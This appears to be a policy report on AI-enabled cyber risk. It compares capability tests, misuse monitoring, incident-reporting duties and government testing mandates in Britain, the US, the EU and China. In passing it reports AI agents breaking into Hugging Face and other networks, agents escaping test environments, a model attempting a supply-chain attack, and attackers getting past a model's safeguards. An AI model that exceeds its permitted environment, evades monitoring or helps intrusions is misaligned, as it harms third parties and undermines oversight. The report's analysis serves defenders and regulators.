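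Despite its one success, Kimi K3 did not match Mythos Preview overall. It averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 of Opus 4.6, which came out in February. On that measure it lagged by about five months, well within AISI's range. CAISI also asked models to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run any code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

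A model's first success still matters to defenders, because an attacker can try repeatedly. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. This is less worrying for a well-defended network, where each failed attempt is another chance to catch the intruder.

By late November, AISI had published no cyber test of an open-weight model newer than Kimi K3, so its public results don't show whether an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by the end of the window. Regularly testing every leading open-weight model on the same ranges would be a cheap improvement.

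AISI had published another test of GPT-6 Astra by 28 September, so by the same calculation an open-weight model might be able to break into a network like Zero Energy between late January and late April 2027. AISI cautions that the past lag doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the latest jumps, so these dates are more useful for planning than as a forecast.

### Misuse that somebody notices

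Developers can monitor how customers use closed models, and this monitoring produced one of the clearest early warnings. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, the first sign of the Chinese espionage campaign that it disclosed on 13 November. The attackers had bypassed the model's safeguards. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. The model also reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, which limited how much it could do unsupervised.

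Egan and Nie (2026), in *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening*, describe a cyber campaign that Anthropic caught as the first known large-scale one to need so little human involvement. They worry more about campaigns that nobody notices. Anthropic caught this one because it happened on Anthropic's own platform, but no developer is watching when a group runs an open-weight model on its own computers. Egan and Nie add that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attacker used AI.

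Events in the second half of 2026 bore them out. In July or August, a developer published ARTEX, a free tool that connects any language model to hacking software. It was meant for penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that criminals had used it since at least August. In one set of attacks, they stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The FBI published its alert on 13 November, at least 74 days after the misuse began. Greig's (2026) *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* reports that the developer had withdrawn the tool by then, but copies and a commercial version were still spreading.

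An alert that comes ten weeks late is still useful to organisations that attackers haven't reached yet. But they would have little time to respond once an attack starts, since some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a network. Decoy systems may provide earlier warning. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon's decoys recorded ARTEX agents from early October, more than five weeks before the FBI's alert. A government could run its own decoys and learn about a new tool without waiting for a victim to report it.

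Officials should track the cost of a successful attack as well as test what models can do. The FBI found that the attackers mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and seldom refuse requests presented as penetration testing. AISI estimated that a full run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who wants to try thousands of poorly defended targets may prefer a cheap model that is good enough to the best one available, so officials who follow only the leading models will miss this risk.

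Similarly, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September but said that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The spring warnings about Mythos Preview came about four months before the first known misuse of ARTEX. They were partly about the wrong danger, because they concerned a model that could find new flaws, but their advice to patch quickly and disconnect unneeded systems was right for both new and familiar flaws.

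Reports of misuse can also be false alarms. When Australia's first online census failed in 2016, officials and the public suspected foreign spies, but months of investigation showed that a badly built system had failed under an amateur attack. Egan and Nie use the case to argue that governments often don't know why a system has failed until they investigate. The same caution applies to the attack that disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but he spoke three days after the department announced the disruption, when the investigation had hardly begun.

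### Weaknesses waiting for an attacker

Governments can also track how quickly attackers exploit software flaws. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, measures the average time attackers take to exploit a flaw after a patch appears. That time fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and five days in 2023. Most of the fall happened before AI models could do much hacking, so a further fall wouldn't by itself show that AI was responsible. The figures also arrive too late to warn of a sudden change, since Mandiant published the 2023 average in October 2024.

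CISA keeps a more current record, a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. It added about 245 in 2025, compared with roughly 185 in each of the previous two years. The increase may mean that attackers are busier or that investigators are getting better at detecting them. CISA lists a flaw only once there is evidence of exploitation, which is too late to warn the first victim, but other organisations can use the catalogue to decide which patches to install first.

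Patching delay is probably the most useful of the three figures, because it shows how much damage a faster attacker could do. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the catalogue's flaws on their systems after patches became available, and about 8% were still open after a year. If patching went at a steady pace, the share still open on day five would be

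0.5^(5 ÷ 55) ≈ 94%.

An attacker who needs five days would therefore find nearly every system unprotected. Halving the attacker's time to two and a half days would raise the share of unprotected systems only to about 97%, and halving the time to patch would lower it to about 88%. Faster patching alone would still leave most systems unprotected, which supports NCSC's advice to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there. These figures are rough because the two firms studied different sets of flaws.

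Critical infrastructure is often slower to fix. According to *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), operators must keep services running, depend on old equipment and have few opportunities to test changes. A national average can therefore look good while water companies are far behind.

In NCSC's annual figures, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: attackers exploited an application open to the internet, tricked staff with phishing messages, misused a valid account or exploited a remote-access service (ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*). A government could sample how many organisations are open to each of these and publish the results by sector, much as Action 2000 did with its traffic-light colours. NCSC notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises in the year to August 2026, but these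 warnings may come after the attacker is inside.

In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose combining such figures to judge how well a country could cope with an AI-related shock. They argue that tests of models alone have limited predictive power because harm also depends on the society in which people use the models. For cyber risk, they suggest tracking patch adoption, the number of security professionals and how well organisations follow good practice. When they tried this on Australia, they found no cybersecurity index with useful detail, and much of the data was out of date. They also had no agreed level of resilience to compare the results with.

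Exposure figures can reveal a problem years ahead, as the inspections of NHS trusts did before WannaCry. But they nearly always look bad, so a minister who is told every year, correctly, that hospitals are vulnerable will find it hard to see why this year is different. The figures are more persuasive alongside a capability test, because together they show that a known weakness has become easier to exploit.

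### Duties to report what went wrong

Near misses could be the best warning of AI agents acting without authorisation, because they involve the same kind of failure as a serious incident but do less harm. However, reporting rules mostly cover more serious events.

| Rule | Who must report | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
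| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | "Serious incidents" | Without undue delay |
| UK proposal of October 2026 | Undecided | Serious incidents and near misses | Undecided |

California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. A developer's loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so a company in OpenAI's position could plausibly argue that it had nothing to report. More promisingly, the law requires large developers to send the state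 regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These could reveal a danger before a model is released.

Europe has a similar gap. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act's voluntary code of practice also gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. If an agent briefly entered another company's network and did no damage, the intrusion might still not be reportable under either.

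A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also doesn't help if nobody discovers the incident. Some of the break-ins by Anthropic's models were months old when the company disclosed them, and even a 72-hour rule would not have produced a report until the company had checked its records. Regulators could shorten the delay more by requiring developers to search the logs of risky tests at fixed intervals than by tightening the deadline.

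Victims have separate reporting duties. A 2022 American law gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report cyber incidents, and Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require regulated organisations to give initial notice within 24 hours. These reports are fast, but victims often can't identify an AI agent, so officials need reports from both sides and someone to match them. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked sharing information about incidents second in importance among all AI security priorities and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

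More reporting would also bring more false alarms. A developer that fears a fine may report every odd result, and a small office could easily miss the one that matters. A short standard form would help, with developers recording what the agent reached, whether it left its permitted environment and what stopped it. Publishing the details afterwards would let others learn from them. AISI did this with its own incident, and in October published an investigation of why the model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack.

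### Someone to put the signals together

The invented alarm system described earlier caught 90% of disasters but also went off in 5% of quiet years, and about 15% of its alarms were genuine. Suppose a second system with the same error rates goes off at the same time. If the two make their mistakes independently, the probability of a real disaster rises to

(0.154 × 0.9) ÷ (0.154 × 0.9 + 0.846 × 0.05) ≈ 77%.

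A government that always waited for two alarms would miss more disasters, because both systems go off before only 81% of them. Capability tests and reports of misuse also aren't fully independent, since news of a powerful model makes people more likely to blame AI for an ordinary attack. But two different kinds of evidence are much stronger than two articles about the same test.

In many governments, nobody has the job of comparing what testers know about models' capabilities, what intelligence agencies know about foreign groups' plans, and what hospitals know about which of their machines are out of date. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), the head of CISA from 2021 to 2025 proposes a council where technical leaders from the AI companies would meet every week with senior intelligence and security officials. The council would examine incidents, near misses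 and new capabilities, including those of foreign and open-weight models, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was. A single White House official would receive its classified assessment and have the authority to order more tests or convene an emergency response.

The proposal is based on the idea that a warning must reach someone who can act on it. The former CISA chief says it requires no new agency or law, which would make the council quick to set up. But the companies' representatives would help judge dangers that could cost their employers money, and without a law they could choose what information to share. Meeting weekly could also encourage the council to find something alarming each time. The council could guard against this by recording a probability for each scenario and later checking how often it was right.

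Egan and Nie want an AI Security Review Board that would investigate incidents after they happen and publish its findings. They model it on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together officials and private experts starting in 2022. After Chinese hackers got into American officials' email through Microsoft's systems in 2023, that board blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by the company, and Microsoft said it was adopting all 16 of the board's recommendations. But the board had part-time members and no power to demand documents. Egan and Nie would give its successor full-time staff, its own budget and subpoena power.

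Such a board would be too slow to warn of next month's attack, but it could show which earlier signals had meant something, so that a weekly council could learn which ones to take seriously. Trump's Super Intelligence Force doesn't yet do either job. Whichever body a government chooses would be safer from dissolution if it were created by law. The Trump administration dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board in early 2025, about a year before Mythos Preview appeared.

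## Who may test a frontier model before release, and on what authority?

A capability test can give a government warning only if testers get the model early enough to run the test. In Britain and the United States, testers need the developer's consent. The European Commission can demand access by law, and China requires checks before a company offers a chatbot to the public. An evaluation mandate is the legal or agreed authority to test a model. It may cover only access, or it may also let officials delay a release and punish a developer who refuses.

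### Britain's access by agreement

AISI has no legal right to test anyone's model. It relies on what its director, Henry de Zoete, calls "long-standing arrangements" with the major developers, who have usually let it test models before release. In September 2026 these arrangements broke down for several weeks.

Anthropic gave American testers access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before launching it on 1 September, but did not give AISI access. This was the first time the company had excluded the institute from pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. De Zoete told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

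On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to give AISI access to the new models until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, AISI still had time to test Astra under that policy a few weeks earlier.

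The Trump administration then changed its mind. On 12 October, 20 days after the September releases, Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reported that developers could again give Britain early access. Narayan, the AI minister, was confident that AISI could test the latest generation of models. But NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that he also said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

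His caution seems justified, because a British law would only partly solve the problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but an American company that had to choose between the two governments would probably obey its own and launch later in Britain. Even if AISI only had to wait for a 30-day American review to finish, it would lose between a seventh and a quarter of the four to seven months that open-weight models have recently taken to catch up. AISI could test a public model after release like any other customer, but the safeguards would be on and attackers could use the model too.

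### American agreements and an unpublished framework

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let CAISI's predecessor test their models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the agreements as memorandums of understanding with no legal force. CAISI reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

Outsiders now learn little about the results. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Some critics fear that the administration could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a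 finding, but outsiders can't check this while the research is unpublished.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, created a second route to early testing. Under the text in the Federal Register, it works as follows:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask about a model that is still under development.
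3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose the partners who get early access.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer five and stay within the terms of the order, and the testers couldn't delay the release to get more time. The order rules out compulsory licensing, but an early draft would have made the vetting compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

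David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that the framework should cover only a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", and that companies could fit 30 calendar days into their other preparations without delaying a launch (Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026)). Covering only step changes would save testers from examining trivial updates, but small updates add up. Four releases that each improve a model's score by 20% would roughly double it (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1), and perhaps none of the four would count as a step change. Testers could avoid missing the combined improvement by comparing each release with the last version they examined instead of the last version released.

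Lawyers disagree about how light the arrangement is. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) call the order "light-touch" in a note to clients. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that it seems intended to achieve much the same result as compulsory approval, through voluntary participation. Mondaq's reading fits later events better. Officials got OpenAI to limit a release in June and asked two companies to withhold models from Britain in September, without invoking any public legal power either time. Mondaq also points out that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Being chosen is valuable because a bank or security firm with early access can repair its systems before its competitors do.

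The rest of the order concerns defence, and could reduce harm even if no developer submitted a model. Trump told the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, where companies and agencies would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which patches to distribute first. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Federal prosecutors must prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

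The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), officials said they had finished it on time but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished in September, when *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra. There is no public list of participants, but the request to withhold models from AISI suggests that Anthropic was also taking part.

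Some people outside the government have seen more of the framework than others. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers had mostly been unable to preview it, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies to learn who takes part, on what terms and under what legal authority. The White House replied that some of the material could be classified, and that it wouldn't necessarily publish the rest (TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

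### Europe can demand access, mostly after launch

The European Commission has much stronger legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through the EU AI Office. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, so officials should hear about many models before release.

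The Commission normally starts by asking for documents and information. If these don't settle whether the developer has complied, or if officials need to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an API or deeper access, including to the source code. It can then tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

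A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

That is enough to make refusal unattractive, though a company might still prefer not to launch in Europe.

The drawback is that the Act has no approval step before release, and it largely exempts research and testing that a developer does before putting a model on the market. Developers who signed the Act's voluntary code of practice promise to send the AI Office a safety report by launch, but if the report arrives on launch day, officials have no time to test the model before release. The threat of a recall may make developers more careful before they release a closed model, but a recall can't remove the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

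### China checks services before the public can use them

China has required checks since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. A company that wants to offer the public a service able to influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators can inspect the service and require the company to explain its training data and how the service works. They can issue warnings, and can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct a problem or the case is serious.

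These checks mostly concern what a model says. The technical standard that Chinese regulators issued in 2024 lists 31 risks, such as subversive or discriminatory content and violations of privacy. A model has to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer. A model could pass these checks and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover an agent that escapes during a company's own tests. They were written for online services, which makes them a poor fit for open-weight models that foreigners download and run themselves. China shows that a government can review large numbers of AI products before launch, but its rules provide little protection from AI-enabled cyber risk.

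### States regulate the audits and the auditors

American states have taken another approach. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to undergo safety audits. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 help establish which outside organisations are fit to check AI developers and systems. An early draft of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, a way to encourage outside scrutiny without requiring it.

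An auditor mainly checks whether a company followed its safety plan, while a capability tester tries to find out what the model can do. A company could therefore pass its audit and then release a model with a dangerous ability that its plan didn't cover. But audits can uncover problems that a short test would miss, such as staff ignoring alarms during training, and auditors don't have to wait for a launch.

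### Two bills in Congress

The American AI Security Act would make testing compulsory. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first releasing them, and again after substantial changes. Developers would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules.

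The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review by another 30. It would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

That last rule protects developers from endless delay, but it makes the mandate only as strong as the NSA's staffing. Suppose the agency can review two models at once and takes the full 60 days for each. It could finish

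2 × 365 ÷ 60 ≈ 12

reviews a year. If developers submitted 20 models and major updates, eight could go out without a completed review. Three models came out on 22 September alone, so a queue isn't far-fetched. The NSA could reduce it by deciding within a few days which models need the full review.

The FRONTIER Act would rely more on private inspectors. Trahan and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, introduced the bill on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in there. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) shows that their discussion draft of the bill, released in June, already contained incident reporting and independent verification, so those ideas predate the break-in.

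The bill's duties increase with a developer's size. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, they begin with any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold.

| Developer | Size, measured over the past 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
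| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan, have a yearly audit, report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The verifiers would have access to the largest developers' unredacted records and assessments at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could restrict or suspend the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. Defying an order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day.

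Such orders require a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The break-in at Hugging Face fell far below that threshold. But the bill's reporting duty is broader than California's, because any loss of control over a model would count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt.

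The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the official in charge raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with computing power below the threshold, the law would not cover those models until Congress amended it. Criminals using ARTEX already prefer cheap models to the best ones.

A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the developer had failed to make adequate fixes that the verifier recommended. This would discourage verifiers from approving everything their clients do. It might also encourage them to recommend every precaution they can think of, much as managers overspent on the year 2000 bug to avoid blame. A verifier is supposed to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so regulators could ask it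 to rank its recommendations by how much each reduces that risk.

The July version would also have stopped states from imposing new obligations of the same kind. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill "the strongest federal proposal to date" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, but wanted state laws to remain in force until the federal replacements were ready. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, warned that the ban on state rules could survive even if a court struck down the bill's transparency rules.

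Trahan's revision of 19 November would largely remove that danger, since stronger state laws would remain in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had released a summary but no full text. Lau and colleagues add that the revision would require audits and disclosure when developers use AI to help build new models with little human involvement. In late November Obernolte still hoped to pass his summer bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

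### The mandates side by side

The table leaves out the state laws, because they deal with audits of companies and not with official tests of a particular model.

| Mandate | Who tests | What brings a model into scope | When access begins | How long it lasts | Can officials delay release? | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK agreements | AISI | Developer's consent | Usually before release | As agreed | No | None |
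| CAISI agreements | CAISI | Developer's consent | Before and after release | As agreed | No | None |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | NSA finds advanced cyber capability | Before release to other partners | Up to 30 days | No | None |
| EU AI Act | AI Office or its experts | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Mostly after launch | No fixed limit | No, but they can restrict or recall | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
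| China's 2023 measures | Company, then regulators | Public service that can influence opinion | Before launch | No fixed limit | Yes | Warning or suspension |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | NSA | Commerce Department rules | Before release or after major changes | 30 days, plus up to 30 | Yes, until the deadline | No lawful release |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July version) | Licensed private verifiers | Very large developer with a model above 10²⁶ operations | At any time | Continuing | Only by emergency order | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

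Of the mandates already in force, only China's lets officials hold back a product until they have checked it, but the check is not aimed at the relevant security risks. The EU can compel developers to give it access to a model, but usually too late to test it before release. The British and American agreements give testers access before release, as long as all parties remain willing.

### What voluntary access is good for

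Governments can arrange voluntary access quickly. Trump's agencies took 60 days to design their framework, and CAISI could sign agreements without waiting for Congress. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would give large developers a year after it became law to publish their safety plans and hire an auditor. At the rate of progress AISI estimated in February, models could complete hacking tasks about six times as long at the end of that year as at the start. A government that waited for a law before testing any models would miss much of what it needed to see.

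Voluntary testing may also make developers more candid. A company that wants a useful test can switch off safeguards, explain odd results and lend engineers, while a company under orders may provide only what its lawyers say is required. AISI's tests of models without their safeguards probably depended on such help. But the export controls on Anthropic gave developers a reason to withhold information about problems, whether their cooperation is voluntary or compulsory.

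Testers also have to be candid, and voluntary access does less to ensure that. Outside evaluators face a "lopsided power dynamic" and possible conflicts of interest with the companies they assess, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The Associated Press notes that developers can limit what these firms see or stop using them. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access to its next model has a reason to soften its report on the current one. A legal right of access would remove that reason for a public body, but it would help a private verifier less because the developer would still be paying it.

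Gottheimer argues that outside firms can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He is probably right about the most sensitive tests, which may draw on classified knowledge of how foreign spies attack networks. For most other tests, a private firm with full access could easily learn more than an agency that has the model for only a few days.

A compulsory test can also give officials too much confidence. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to draw conclusions from test results about settings other than those in which testers ran the model. If a law allows release after a successful review, companies and the public might treat a pass as proof of safety. Officials would do better to state what they tested and what they didn't have time to examine.

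### Secret tests and secret rules

There are good reasons to keep some of the American framework secret. If developers knew the exact test questions, they could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a detailed list of the tasks that worry the NSA might interest foreign attackers. These reasons don't apply to who takes part, how long reviews last or how officials choose trusted partners, because those facts wouldn't help anyone break into a computer.

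Secrecy about the rules also creates problems for the government. A small developer can't easily prepare for a threshold it doesn't know, and Congress can't tell whether a review found a problem that officials ignored. Officials could also favour a friendly company more easily if nobody could compare its treatment with a competitor's. The administration could keep the test items classified but publish the procedure, along with a yearly count of the models reviewed and the releases that changed as a result. This is practical, since AISI publishes detailed accounts of its cyber ranges without giving attackers a usable method.

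### Models that nobody has released

The hardest problem for all these mandates is a model that a company uses internally before release, like the one OpenAI was testing when its agents broke into Hugging Face. A voluntary or compulsory review starting a month before launch might have come too late to prevent the break-in.

Several of the new proposals repeat the mistake. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems after a serious incident, but it covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, yet that attack would apparently be excluded on both counts (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The American AI Security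 Act likewise ties its review to release.

The FRONTIER Act does better because it would require large developers to explain in their safety plans how they decide whether to use a model internally, and would let the commerce secretary restrict internal use in an emergency. Its verifiers could examine records at any time. An emergency restriction would still depend on someone noticing the danger early and on the danger being large enough to justify an order.

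A government could instead give testers access during training. Developers usually know months ahead how much computing power a model will need, and the European notification rule already relies on this. Testers could examine an intermediate version before the company gives its agents internet access or lets them work without close supervision. The test would be less accurate because the model would still be changing, and companies would object to showing unfinished work. But testing would happen before the stage at which the summer's incidents occurred.

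Earlier testing would also give more people access to dangerous models. Several of the agents that broke out of test environments in 2026 did so while Irregular, an outside testing firm, was evaluating them, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026), and AISI's own agents acted against real people. Trump's order requires protection for the developer's secrets while the government has a model, but it doesn't explicitly require testers to keep the model away from other people's systems. Any law that gives testers earlier access should set rules for containing the model during the test, and apply them to both public agencies and private firms.

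## Can a government commit in advance to act on a warning?

A government that receives an alarming test result still has to decide how to respond. The Trump administration took 56 days to do so after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Officials could save much of this time by choosing a response before they know which model will require it. Such a commitment specifies a threshold, the measure that follows when a model crosses it, the person who decides whether a model has crossed it, and the deadline for acting. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, describes a broader blueprint that matches particular capabilities or harms to possible responses.

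A commitment may also make it less risky for politicians to act before an incident. When Howard Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models in June, people could reasonably wonder whether the administration was punishing a company it disliked. Voters have less reason to suspect this when a minister applies a rule that was published a year earlier and covers whichever company reaches the threshold first.

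### From a test result to a restricted release

Suppose a country passes a law based on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The national testing institute runs each new frontier model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. If the model completes the attack at least three times, the developer may offer it only to approved defenders for 30 days. The institute's director certifies the result, and the restriction takes effect two days later unless the minister blocks it and publishes the reasons. A case under this invented law might go as follows:

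1. Day 0: The developer gives the institute a model that it wants to release, with the safeguards switched off.
2. Day 5: The model has completed the attack four times in ten. A second team checks the logs for mistakes in the set-up.
3. Day 8: The director certifies the result and informs the developer and the minister.
4. Day 10: The minister hasn't objected, so the restriction begins. Banks, hospital software suppliers and maintainers of important open-source code get the model, but the public doesn't.
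5. Days 10 to 40: The defenders use the model to find and repair flaws. The developer improves its safeguards, and the institute tries to get round them.
6. Day 40: The restriction ends, unless the director certifies that the safeguards still fail.

The response time is ten days, compared with 116 days for Trump's June order and the review framework it called for. Passing the law would take far longer, but the country would have to do it only once, before the warning.

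The required number of successes is a compromise between two errors, as the table shows.

| Model's true success rate | Chance of at least 1 success in 10 | Chance of at least 3 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 1% |
| 10% | 65% | 7% |
| 30% | 97% | 62% |
| 60% | Over 99% | 99% |

A law that requires three successes will rarely restrict a weak model, but it has a 38% chance of missing a model that succeeds 30% of the time. More runs would reduce both errors. With 40 runs and a threshold of eight successes, the institute would restrict that model about 94% of the time and a model with a 10% success rate only about 4% of the time. AISI estimates that a full run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so 40 runs would cost about $3,400, far less than wrongly delaying a product.

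### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky helped develop this approach in 2023 and explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He calls the capability a tripwire. His main example is a model that could give a novice good enough advice to build a chemical or biological weapon. A developer could release such a model only if determined users would reliably fail to get that advice, and would have to store the model where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it.

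People who disagree about the danger can still agree on the commitment, because it provides safeguards if the capability arrives soon and requires little more than some tests if it never does. Karnofsky also recommends a buffer, with safeguards starting when a model gets close to the tripwire, before anyone has shown that it can do the real task, because most tests are easier than that task.

Karnofsky saw voluntary promises as practice for regulation, which he thought might be possible in about two years, around the autumn of 2026. In a follow-up that December, he noted significant interest from industry leaders and governments (Karnofsky, 2024). He didn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits.

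### What developers promise now

The leading developers have written very different cyber thresholds, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares. OpenAI has two levels. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. Google DeepMind's threshold instead depends on whether a model would help attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold before Google's, because OpenAI's is based on what the model can do and Google's on how much damage would follow.

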